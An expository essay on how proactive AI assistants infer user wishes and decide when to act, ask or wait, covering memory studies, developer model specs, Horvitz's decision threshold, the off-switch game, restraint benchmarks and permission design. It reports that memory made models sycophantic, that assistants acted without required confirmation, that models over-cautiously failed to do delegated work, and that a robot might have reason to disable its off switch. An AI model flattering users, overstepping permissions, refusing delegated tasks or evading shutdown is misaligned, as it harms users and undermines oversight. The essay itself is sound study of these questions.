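An assistant that only watched could correct many of these mistakes as it saw new behaviour. Once it acts, the record reflects its choices as well as the person's. Suppose Ana's assistant misses the hospital mail and starts declining the Monday call for her. She will then probably be absent the following week whatever she wants, so her absence is almost no evidence of her wishes. If the assistant counts that absence like the earlier ones, its estimate that she wants to leave rises from 71% to 82%. After four such weeks the estimate reaches 96%, and nearly all of the increase comes from the assistant's own actions.

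Silence can mislead the assistant in a similar way. Suppose it tells Ana that it has declined the call, and she doesn't object. How strongly her silence suggests approval depends on how likely she would be to object if she disapproved. Suppose people who approve stay silent 95% of the time, and people who disapprove object 80% of the time once they have read the message. If everyone reads it, silence is almost five times as likely from someone who approves (0.95 divided by 0.20), which is decent evidence of approval. If people read only 30% of such messages, someone who disapproves will stay silent 76% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.25, so silence is almost no evidence of approval.

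These figures are invented, but the problem is probably worst for the people an assistant has misread. For example, whatever keeps Ana from her calls may also keep her from her messages.

The assistant can also change what the person wants. When Ana's colleagues see her decline every week, they may give part of her project to someone else. By the time she is free again, she may have little reason to join the call and may choose to stop attending. The record would look the same whether the assistant had predicted her wish or caused it. For the more serious cases, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent overrides a person's preferences when it pushes them into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own goals. But an assistant would already have to know those goals to apply this definition.

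Designers can reduce the problem by having the assistant label its own actions in the record and leave them out when it estimates what the person wants. The assistant can also learn from explicit reactions, such as an edit or a complaint, as Shao and colleagues' Coco does, and give them more weight than silence. But labels can't recover evidence that the assistant's actions prevented. For example, if the assistant declined the fourth call, the record won't show whether Ana would have joined.

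### Experiments with accurate but misleading memories

Several experiments from 2026 test part of this problem. Researchers give a model stored information about a user, usually true, and check whether that information distorts responses when it is irrelevant or should not be decisive.

*Beyond Similarity* (2026) compares agents with and without a memory of the user. The memories are truthful and come from ordinary interactions, and nobody is trying to trick the agent. One test measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when the task calls for an objective or balanced answer. Memory roughly doubled the average failure rate, from 19.3% to between about 37.5% and 44.9%. An assistant with this weakness might treat a remark Ana once made about pointless meetings as a preference to act on.

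In the same experiments, memory affected actions as well as answers. An agent using a tool has to fill in parameters, such as a date, an amount or a recipient. Personal memories biased these choices, and the failure rate rose substantially, an effect that *Beyond Similarity* calls tool-call drift. For example, an assistant that remembers someone's business-class work trips might book business class for a family holiday. A permission to book flights would allow this unless it also limited the price.

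*OP-Bench* (2026) looks for the cause by measuring attention, the weight a language model gives to each part of its input as it produces an answer. After the researchers adjusted for length, retrieved memories received substantially more attention than the user's question in every task. Memory also made the models' language more flattering and led them to answer related questions in similar ways. The researchers conclude that systems retrieve too many memories and apply them indiscriminately. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences an answer, so these measurements support the explanation but don't prove it.

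The contents of the memory matter too. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) scores models on restraint, giving higher scores for fewer unnecessary, private, repetitive, outdated or awkward uses of personal facts. It varied the written memories given to GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash. Adding three sensitive events lowered their scores by 1.3 and 3.0 points, and adding counts of how often things had happened lowered them by 0.6 and 0.9. When each model used a memory written by the other, one score rose by 1.5 points and the other fell by 4.7. These effects are mostly small and the paper explains them only tentatively, but they suggest that how an assistant summarises a person can affect how tactfully a model later behaves. GPT-5.5 in particular seemed to treat anything in the memory as safe to reuse.

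*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple change to the common practice of giving a model its memories as one long list. The researchers sorted the memories by area of life, without changing their content or the models, and tested seven models on *PersistBench*. The best format reduced cross-domain leakage by a modest 8.8% on average, and the models remained as useful as before. *PersistBench* includes cases in which a memory should help, so a model cannot do well just by ignoring everything it knows about the user.

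Researchers designed these tests to provoke failures, so the rates do not estimate how often an assistant misreads someone in an ordinary week. Most of the tests also involve conversation rather than action. Even so, they expose a gap in the usual way of checking a user model, which is to ask people whether each statement about them is true, as Shaikh and colleagues did. An assistant could still misuse statements that the person has confirmed.

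### How developers tell models to interpret people

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should interpret users. These documents supply some of the normative assumptions that an assistant cannot get from observation.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith list several things Claude should consider when someone gives it a task. One is the person's immediate desires, meaning the specific outcomes they are asking for, which Claude should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so a substantial rewrite would be too liberal.

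Final goals are the motives behind a request. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. Claude may be right that the user wants working code and still not have permission to change all of it.

Background desiderata are standards that a person might not mention even if asked about their goals, such as keeping a program in the language it already uses. The example of the files on the desktop involves this kind of standard. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to give weight to their long-term wellbeing. They consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. The same test would help with the midnight email, but the assistant would still have to work out what the person would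 endorse.

Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, avoid assuming too much about what someone "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Askell and Carlsmith also consider it a fault for Claude to ask more questions than a simple task needs.

OpenAI issued a new version of the Model Spec for its GPT models on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models now take more consequential actions and so need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the central passage on interpretation. OpenAI rejects purely literal obedience, but it also objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the model would then replace the person's judgment with its own. If someone might regret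 sending an angry email, the model can raise the possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on memory and other context. Under this section, a model should not use information about someone "merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misinterpreted or wrong for the audience. For instance, if a user has mentioned a pregnancy in private, a draft to that user's colleagues must not reveal it. The model should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and it should not turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference unless the user says so. An inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction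 of equal or higher rank. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask.

These rules address several of the common misreadings almost by name. They also fit proactive assistants better than Askell and Carlsmith's account of immediate desires and final goals, whose examples all begin with a request. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases. This criticism seems to apply to one example that KIberblick describes, in which an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. Few people would disagree, partly because changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. The case of a fourth missed meeting is harder because it includes no such warning sign.

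The Spec also covers what an agent does beyond its immediate task. In March 2026 OpenAI said it expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The October version adds that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from root level, where only OpenAI sets the rules, to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. Models must still treat side effects as real by default, even when a task looks like a test.

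### Ana's case under both documents

Suppose first that the assistant has found the email about the hospital visits. Under Claude's constitution, the most plausible interpretation is that Ana cannot attend for now and wants to keep her place. She has made no request, so she has no immediate desire for Claude to interpret. Her final goal may be to stay on good terms with the team, and she very likely has an unstated standard that colleagues should not learn about the hospital from her software. She should decide whether to leave the call. As in the example of the bugs, Claude would point out that the visits clash with the call and perhaps draft a note to the team, but it would not remove her from the invitation.

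The Spec supports a similar conclusion. Ana's three absences are behaviour, not a stated preference, so a GPT model should not conclude that she has given up the call for good. Under the rule about private information, the model would not mention the hospital in any message to the team. Declining the whole series would also have a side effect, because her colleagues would see it and might act on it.

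The two documents differ more if the search misses the email. Claude would then estimate a 71% chance that Ana wants to leave, making that the most plausible interpretation, and would have to recognise on its own that 71% is still ambiguous. The Spec gives somewhat better protection because its distinction between what a user said and what the model inferred applies with or without the email. Even so, the model has to decide whether the matter is unclear or sensitive enough to raise with her, and without the email a regular team call looks neither unclear nor sensitive.

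Written guidance cannot supply a fact that the assistant failed to find, and a model may not follow the guidance. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Even a clear instruction from Ana might not settle what she wants, though both companies give explicit wishes great weight. Suppose she had once told the assistant to keep her Mondays manageable and not to bother her about it. The assistant would still have to decide whether that covers leaving a team call, because she gave the instruction before the hospital visits began and probably never considered the question.

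## How an assistant decides whether to act, ask or wait

If Ana's assistant estimates a 0.71 probability that she wants to leave the Monday call, it could decline the whole series for her, ask her, or do nothing. The best choice also depends on how much a right guess would help her, how much a wrong one would harm her, and how much trouble a question would be for her. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, showed in 1999 how to weigh these factors against each other, and assistants developed by researchers still use versions of the method.

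### Horvitz's principles and the Office Assistant

Horvitz wrote *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* in response to a dispute among researchers. Some were building agents that watched what people did and acted for them, while others wanted better tools that people would operate themselves. Horvitz proposed combining the two in a mixed-initiative interface, where either the person or the software can take the next step, and listed twelve principles for designing one. According to these principles, software should consider how unsure it is about the user's goal and how busy the user is, and ask when a doubt matters enough to justify the interruption. Users should be able to dismiss a wrong guess easily, and software that is unsure should do less but do it correctly.

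Horvitz's example was LookOut, which added automatic scheduling to Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want their calendar. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the person wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar and filled one in. If the message gave no exact date, LookOut showed the relevant week and left the person to choose a day. It also waited a few seconds before offering help, and longer after long messages, because people wanted time to read. Its mistakes did little harm because the user could correct or discard a tentative appointment before anyone else saw it, whereas the organiser would see a wrongly declined invitation.

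The method grew out of an earlier Microsoft project on helping people use office software, described in *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998). The researchers first tested whether human experts could provide this help. Experts in another room watched a user's screen and typed advice, which the user believed came from an experimental program. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually uncertain. Bad advice caused problems because users took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts then saw them using those features, concluded that they had guessed right, and gave more of the same advice. With practice, the experts became more cautious and phrased their advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x").

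The team's prototype for Excel estimated both what help a user needed and whether they would welcome it at that moment. A small window appeared only when the second estimate passed a threshold the user had set. Horvitz recalls in *Lumiere Project* that the window included a "volume control", a slider that let people ask for more or fewer interruptions. If the user ignored the window, it displayed an apology and closed.

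Microsoft released a descendant of this work in 1997 as the Office Assistant, an animated character that appeared by default as a paperclip and became known as Clippy. The released version left out the calculation of when to offer help. It used its probabilistic model only when the user asked for something, and fairly simple rules to determine when to offer unrequested tips. According to Horvitz, the researchers had worried that these tips would distract people. *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman et al., 2019) describes Clippy as "often hated" during its time in Office.

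Clippy's best-known tip appeared when someone typed "Dear" and a name, then pressed return. It said they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, an insider's history of the product, singles out this trigger as the great mistake. Clippy probably guessed the goal correctly nearly every time, but it had almost nothing useful to offer. Someone who has already begun a letter needs little help with it, and accepting the offer opened a complicated series of options that most people did not use.

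The two accounts differ on the underlying cause. Horvitz hoped that later versions would adopt the researchers' approach to timing, whereas Hardcore Software argues that the technology was inadequate because Office had too many commands for it to guess well. Clippy's reception can't show which account is right, because the released product did not use the researchers' method to time its interruptions.

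### The threshold for acting

Suppose an assistant is considering one action that would serve one goal. Let p be the probability that the person has that goal. If they do, acting leaves them better off than doing nothing by an amount G, the gain. If they don't, it leaves them worse off by L, the loss. On average, acting is then worth

pG − (1 − p)L

compared with doing nothing. This is positive when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(G + L) > L, so the assistant should act rather than do nothing when

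p > L / (L + G)

Horvitz reaches the same rule by giving a value to each of four outcomes: acting or not acting, when the person does or does not have the goal. The gain is how much better acting is than not acting when the person has the goal, and the loss is how much worse it is when they don't. The threshold, which is how probable the goal must be before the assistant acts, depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If they are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and if the loss is nine times the gain, it is 0.9. The gain and loss can change during the day. An unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating, which raises the threshold. Someone in a hurry may benefit more from help, which lowers it.

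Suppose that declining the series saves Ana 5 minutes if she wants to leave, because she would otherwise have to write to the organiser. If she wants to stay, she loses 60 minutes explaining the mistake, rejoining and catching up. The threshold for acting is then 60/65, or about 0.92. The assistant's estimate of 0.71 is well below that. Although Ana probably wants to leave, declining would lose her about 13.9 minutes on average (0.71 × 5 − 0.29 × 60 ≈ −13.9).

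Asking is the third option. Suppose that a question takes a minute of Ana's time, that she answers it correctly, and that the assistant does what she says. She then gets the 5 minutes if she wants to leave and loses only the minute if she doesn't, so asking is worth 5p − 1. These are the values in minutes at several of the probabilities the assistant might reach:

| Probability that Ana wants to leave | Decline the series | Ask her | Wait |
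|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −47.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 0.38 | −35.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.71 | −13.9 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0 |

Asking is better than waiting when 5p is more than 1, which means p is above 0.20. Compared with acting, asking takes a minute but avoids a 60-minute mistake with probability 1 − p, so asking is better when 60(1 − p) is more than 1, which means p is below about 0.98.

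Because this range is wide, the assistant doesn't need a precise probability. Asking is best at 0.71 and also at 0.38, which is the estimate if a single cause explains Ana's absences. After the assistant finds the hospital email, the estimate is about 0.20, where asking and waiting are worth the same.

That last result also shows a limit of the method. If Ana is in hospital on Mondays, the most useful thing might be a draft telling her team when she will be back, but the calculation compares only the options someone has put into it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of how AI systems should take initiative, credits mixed-initiative research with the sharpest early account of timing, but notes that this research deals with a candidate service or notification within a limited interaction. An assistant also has to come up with the candidates.

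### What a question costs

If a question would set Ana back more than about 4.6 minutes, asking it would not be the best choice at any probability. A message that breaks her concentration could easily set her back that long, even if she needs only seconds to answer. The assistant can often avoid this by holding the question until she is free.

*Sensible Agent* (Du and Lee, 2025) compared a voice-controlled assistant for augmented-reality headsets with one that offered suggestions people could accept, for instance by nodding. The ten participants took longer with the suggestions (28.5 seconds on average, against 16.4 with voice control), but they rated the experience higher (6.0 out of 7, against 3.8) and found it much less mentally demanding. The time a question takes may therefore be a poor measure of how much it burdens the user. However, the study compared suggestions with spoken requests,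 so it does not show whether people would rather confirm an action than have the assistant carry it out without asking.

An assistant can also ask about the user's goal at the start. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps people stay on task. The user types what they intend to do, the assistant asks up to two clarifying questions, and it then checks the screen every two seconds for signs of distraction. In a three-week trial with 22 people, a language model classified them as off task 10.4% of the time, compared with 16.6% when they used a simple reminder program. Some participants still found the notifications a burden. Even with a stated goal, the assistant had to determine whether a particular video was part of the task.

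Someone also has to supply the costs and benefits, which long made Horvitz's method hard to use outside narrow tasks. Shaikh and colleagues, who include Horvitz, had Gumbo's language model estimate them from the information it had about the user. Gumbo shows a suggestion when the expected value of interrupting is higher than that of staying quiet, and it counts a missed chance to help against staying quiet. This makes the method much more general, although the stakes are now guesses as well as the goal. Too many suggestions still got through because the calculation treated each one separately, even though a tenth suggestion in ten minutes is more annoying than the first. The researchers added a limit of one suggestion a minute, which is still a lot. Repeated questions also become more annoying, and people may answer them less carefully as they become routine.

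*PRISM* (2026) describes a related method that separately estimates whether a person needs help and whether they would accept it. Its threshold depends on the estimated need and on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed opportunity. To save computation, the agent reasons at length only about cases close to the threshold.

A single probability also doesn't show why the assistant is unsure. *Vision* (2026), a paper on how proactive assistants could use estimates of their own uncertainty, argues that the same probability may call for different responses depending on what the assistant doesn't know. A home assistant might adjust the lights by itself in a situation it has seen many times, but only suggest the change in a new one. If Ana has decided to leave and her assistant doesn't know it, asking her will settle the matter. If she hasn't decided, the question may only press her into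 a hasty answer, and it would be better to wait. The assistant could also search her mail again, which requires nothing from her. Early versions of Lumière estimated which missing facts were worth obtaining, whether by asking the user or by gathering more information about the program and the user's activity.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reached a similar result by asking when a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off. In their model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot is trying to do what is best for that person but does not know U, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

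A rational person who knows U will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Deferring to that person is therefore worth the larger of U and 0, whatever U turns out to be. Acting is worth U, and switching off is worth 0, so deferring can never be worse than either:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average over the values the robot thinks U could take. If the robot believes U could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better, even when the robot is fairly confident, because the person will stop only the actions that would have done harm.

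In Ana's case, U is 5 with probability 0.71 and −60 with probability 0.29. Deferring to her has an expected value of 0.71 × 5, or 3.55 minutes, compared with −13.85 for acting and 0 for stopping. Subtracting a minute for the question gives 2.55 minutes, which is rounded in the table. This calculation is thus the off-switch game with a minute deducted for asking. The guarantee no longer holds with that deduction, because when the robot is almost certain that an action is good or bad, deferring gains it very little, and even a small deduction can make asking the worse choice.

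Human error weakens the guarantee too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. They also consider an adult who sometimes decides wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

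σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability of being overruled)

Responsiveness is how sharply the chance of permission rises as the action becomes more valuable to the person. The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the person's decisions depend closely on what is good for them. It has less reason when it already has a strong view and expects the person to overrule it, perhaps by mistake.

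Asking Ana is worth much less if she sometimes gives the wrong answer, perhaps because she taps a button without reading. If she answers wrongly 5% of the time, regardless of whether she wants to leave or stay, the value of asking falls from 2.6 minutes to about 1.5. At about 12%, asking is worth no more than leaving her alone. She could also read the question properly and still misjudge the consequences of leaving the call.

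*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original model's assumptions about normal distributions and human error are usually unrealistic. It analyses the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. The conclusion that deference depends on both the robot's doubt and the person's reliability is therefore not merely a result of assuming a normal distribution.

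Overconfidence is harder to handle because it removes the assistant's reason to ask. Suppose Ana's assistant estimates the probability at 0.99 when the evidence supports only 0.71. It calculates that declining would save her an average of 4.4 minutes and asking 4.0, so it declines, and she loses an average of 13.9 minutes. If the assistant counted its own declines as Ana's absences, its estimate would exceed 0.98 after six weeks, and the method would no longer favor asking. The calculation can't reveal the error because the inflated probability is one of its inputs.

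Too much doubt can make an assistant less useful. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Additional doubt made it more willing to defer but less valuable, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. In their model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. They note that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable its off switch, gather information from those sources, and then decide for itself.

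### Choosing how far to go

An assistant can also do part of a job, rather than all or none of it. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) divides intervention depth into three levels. The assistant can prepare, by gathering or organising material without presenting it or changing anything; suggest, by presenting work for the person to review; or execute, by acting without further confirmation.

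Stopping earlier usually makes a wrong guess less harmful. Suppose Ana's assistant drafts a message withdrawing her from the call but doesn't send it. The draft saves her 3 minutes if she wants to leave, and deleting it takes her 1 minute if she doesn't. Because a wrong guess now does little harm, the threshold for acting falls from 0.92 to 0.25. The probability that she wants to leave is still 0.71, which is now high enough to act on, and the draft saves her a net average of about 1.8 minutes. Asking would save slightly more, but the assistant would have to interrupt her.

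Similarly, Shaikh and colleagues let Gumbo complete a suggestion only if doing so has no irreversible side effects, so it may search for suit rental shops but not place an order.

The right depth also depends on what the person is willing to hand over. Oh and colleagues describe a developer who lets an agent edit test code freely but wants to review changes to the application itself. If the developer starts reviewing the test edits too, they have probably lost some trust in the agent. An assistant can learn something about people's trust from how much control they keep, even if they never mention it.

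### Proactivity-Gym

To test these judgments, Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym, a simulation in which an agent helps a user over 7 to 10 days. Its ten scenarios cover areas such as travel, health and finance. Each has three versions of the user: a Reviewer who wants to approve changes, a Planner who lets the agent prepare things, and an Operator who delegates certain actions outright. The agent's actions on one day affect what happens later.

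In one scenario, a user called Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. A good agent notices that Jordan's laptop also needs a £10 cable. The goal is the same for the Reviewer, the Planner and the Operator, but the agent's permissions differ. For the Reviewer, it should ask before saving a purchase plan or placing an order. For the Planner, it may save the plan but not buy anything. For the Operator, it may buy both items for £160.

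The researchers tested nine models in 23 configurations, each combining a model with one of three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions). Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 65.1 out of 100 for the quality of its work, but it chose the depth the user wanted only 52.4% of the time. The other models did so between 39% and 51% of the time. The main tests had the models' reasoning modes turned off, but more reasoning did not much improve their judgment of how far to go. When the researchers gave GPT 5.6 Sol its highest reasoning setting, its quality score rose from 50.0 to 58.9, while the share of tasks where it chose the right depth rose only from about 51% to 54%.

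In many of the errors, the models were too cautious. When the user had fully delegated a task, the models failed to make a valid attempt at the action 77% of the time, and even Claude Opus 5 failed 46% of the time. This is safer than acting without permission, but people who delegate a job may still have to do it themselves.

### One misjudged intervention

Oh and colleagues also asked 30 students and professionals to read accounts of an assistant's behaviour over a simulated week and rate how much they would trust it if they were the user. In one account, the user is taking a language class and tells the assistant to get confirmation before adding any review session. The assistant asks first on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a 15-minute session and a reminder without asking, then reports what it did. The time is free and the content is correct.

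Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. When the assistant chose the right depth and then the wrong one, trust fell by 1.86 points on average, even though its work was correct throughout. When it went from the wrong depth to the right one, trust rose by only 1.27. When it chose the right depth, then the wrong one, then the right one again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the final intervention as highly appropriate (4.71).

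Participants were more willing to accept an unnecessary request for approval than an unauthorised action. When the user had required approval, 68% of comparisons favoured an assistant that asked first but left out a detail over one that did complete work without asking. When the user had delegated the job, participants chose less complete work that respected the delegation only 15% of the time. Their tolerance for unnecessary requests had limits, though, and one participant stopped trusting an assistant that asked twice more after the user had told it not to.

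The study is a limited guide to everyday use because its participants were familiar with language models and read about an assistant instead of using one. In the published example, the assistant also disobeyed an instruction the user had given twice, which is a clearer fault than misjudging an unstated preference. The drop may therefore not be the same size for Ana, who has given her assistant no rule about the call.

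The finding still points to a gap in the threshold calculation, which treats any action on a correctly inferred goal as a gain. Ana may want to leave the call and still resent software that withdraws her without asking. Suppose that after any such action she spends extra time checking what else the assistant has done. If the checking takes more than one minute, asking is better than declining even if the assistant is certain she wants to leave, and if it takes more than five, doing nothing is also better than declining.

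The study also supports waiting for a better time to help. Participants accepted correct help in 26.7% of cases when it competed with work they were doing, but accepted help prepared overnight in 97.8%, even when it would need correcting in the morning. When immediate help would take only ten minutes to review and would not put a deadline at risk, participants preferred the overnight version in 64.4% of responses.

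### Scoring an assistant for staying silent

Developers who want assistants to wait at the right moments need to measure whether they do, which is hard because silence produces no output to grade. Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus* argues that silence should be an explicit decision, alongside notifying the user, asking a question and drafting something, and proposes scoring that decision. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026), on assistants for shops, similarly makes "Hold" one of five choices. The system forecasts what will happen if it says nothing, and the paper tests the value of this forecast by removing it and leaving everything else unchanged.

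The simplest way to score silence is to reward it wherever help is unwelcome. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants in physical settings, gives a silent system the full 3 points in cases where it should not intervene. A crashed system would also get full marks there, so the benchmark separately measures how often a system speaks when someone needs help. *AgentAbstain* (2026) addresses the same problem by pairing tasks in which an agent should act with tasks in which it should hold back, so an agent that always acts or always holds back will fail one task in each pair.

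Proactivity-Gym also checks why an agent stays silent. When the agent should do nothing, for example because the user has already solved the problem, Oh and colleagues give credit based on whether it looked at the evidence that justified doing nothing. They are stricter when two jobs compete for the user's time. The agent must then choose the urgent job and explicitly postpone the other, and saying nothing about the other does not count. The models chose the right job 44% of the time but explicitly postponed the other only 11% of the time. Some models may have prioritized correctly without saying so.

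*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on restraint, with 20 annotators judging 8,000 responses from ten models. An agent saw events in a person's mail, calendar and other apps up to a certain moment, could look up more information, and then either intervened or did nothing. The annotators accepted doing nothing when it was the right choice and marked it as an error when the person needed help.

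Of the 3,575 responses that annotators rejected, 61% came too early or went too far. Interventions were almost three times as likely to be premature as late. The two best models were also among those that most often did nothing. Gemini 3.8 Flash did nothing 30% of the time and had 73% of its responses accepted, while Claude Opus 5.5 did nothing 32% of the time and had 70% accepted. Qwen3.8-27B almost always intervened, so it never failed to offer help that was needed, but annotators accepted only 55% of its responses.

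An assistant that holds back must also do so at the right times. Qwen3.5-9B did nothing 21% of the time, and nearly half of those decisions were mistakes, compared with about a quarter for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini, the better model, also searched more, averaging about four rounds per response compared with one for Qwen.

*HALO* seems to show that assistants do too much, while Proactivity-Gym shows them failing to do jobs that people have delegated. These results are compatible because current models appear to have a habit of telling the user about things, even when the user needs nothing yet or has already told them to go ahead. In *HALO*, 69% of all responses only drew something to the user's attention, without preparing or carrying out any work.

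## How permissions limit what an assistant can do

Better guesses and timing make mistakes rarer, but Ana's assistant will still make some. Permissions limit how much harm a wrong guess can do, though they don't make one less likely. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) likewise divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which Anthropic calls the "blast radius". Anthropic reports that safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing as agents become more capable and people give them more access.

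### Least privilege

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the standard rule for permissions in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of least privilege, every program and every user should have only the rights that the job requires. A program that prints documents needs to read them and use the printer, so it should have no right to change them or open anyone's mail. If the program has a bug, it can do only the damage those rights allow. They also advised designers to list what a program may do and refuse everything else. A mistake in that list usually causes a refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions can go unnoticed for years.

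The principle is easy to apply when the job is known in advance, as with a printing program that does the same thing every day. But an assistant may seek a refund on Monday and plan a trip on Tuesday, and permissions that cover both tasks give it more access than either one needs. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting an email, where whether the action is appropriate depends on what the email contains and whether the user wants to clear out trash.

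A job can also grow after it has started. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to carry out a to-do list that someone has emailed. Nobody can know which permissions this requires until the assistant has read the email. When the assistant infers the goal, the only description of the job is the assistant's own guess.

### Six layers of permission

Designers can limit an assistant at several points, and an action has to pass every check that applies to it. Ordinary software runs these checks, so the result does not depend on the model's inferences. The guarantees below hold as long as that software works properly.

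The broadest limit is which accounts the user connects. When Ana connects her mail, the provider issues a token, a secret string that its servers check for on every request. An assistant with no token for her bank account cannot move her money, whatever it has concluded about her finances. It may still learn about them from the statements the bank sends to her inbox. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* points out that assistants become more useful as they get more data. It adds that OpenAI left users of the earlier ChatGPT agent to decide how much to share.

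A token can also be read-only, in which case the provider refuses any request to change data. An assistant with read-only access to a calendar can't alter an entry it misunderstands, but it can still act on the misunderstanding elsewhere, for instance by emailing a colleague about the entry.

The third limit is the list of tools. To decline a meeting, a language model produces a request that names a tool, an operation such as "decline meeting", and the harness carries out the request only if that tool exists. Without a tool for deleting mail, the assistant cannot delete any, even if it infers with high confidence that Ana wants an empty inbox. This guarantee fails if another tool can delete mail, as a browser logged in to her account could and a command line might.

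Software can also check a tool's inputs, such as a recipient, a folder or an amount. A rule might let the assistant send mail only to colleagues, or save files only in one folder. If the model then calls the mail tool with an outside address, the software blocks the call. A cap of $50 per payment still allows a hundred payments of $50, so the software also has to keep a running total. Shi and colleagues compared their system with an older defence that removed unneeded tools but ignored inputs. The older defence blocked fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work, because it could only allow or block a whole tool.

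An assistant that writes and runs its own code needs an isolated workspace, because code can do things that aren't on any list of tools. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its coding agent, describes a sandbox, a restricted area that usually covers only the current project and has no network access by default. The operating system enforces these limits. It uses Seatbelt on Macs and a combination of seccomp and Landlock on Linux, according to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 conference talk. If Codex runs a disastrous clean-up command, it may ruin the project, but it can't delete files elsewhere on the disk.

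A sandbox does not protect Ana's calendar, because the calendar is on the provider's servers and the assistant reaches it with a token. Designers therefore try to keep tokens out of the sandbox. AI News reports that OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, stores credentials outside the environment where model-written code runs, so that a malicious command there cannot steal them.

All of these rights last until someone withdraws them, unless they have an expiry date. The server that issued a token can refuse it after that date, so a forgotten job stops even if the assistant would have continued it. Expiry does not undo anything the assistant has already done. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, says businesses can set expiry dates for Codex access tokens and revoke them early. Expiry would also help keep a dot from collecting broad access through small grants, because a grant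 that ended with its task would not add to the next one.

### Ana's permissions as a policy

Ana's permissions fit into a short policy:

| Tool | Rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read calendar, read mail | Allow | The account is Ana's |
| Move meeting, decline meeting | Allow | The meeting is in Ana's calendar |
| Send mail | Allow | The message comes from Ana's account |
| Pay | Forbid | Always |
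| Delete | Forbid | Always |

The software looks for a matching "forbid" rule first, then for a matching "allow" rule, and blocks any action that matches neither. Suppose Ana is in hospital on Mondays and wants to keep her place on the team call. Her assistant proposes three actions.

| Proposed action | Result | Would Ana want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the whole series of Monday calls | Allowed | No |
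| Delete old mail about the calls | Blocked | No |
| Pay for parking at the hospital | Blocked | Probably |

The policy gives the right result only for the deletion. It blocks a payment that would have helped her, and it allows the assistant to decline the series because the rule doesn't depend on the assistant's reason for declining.

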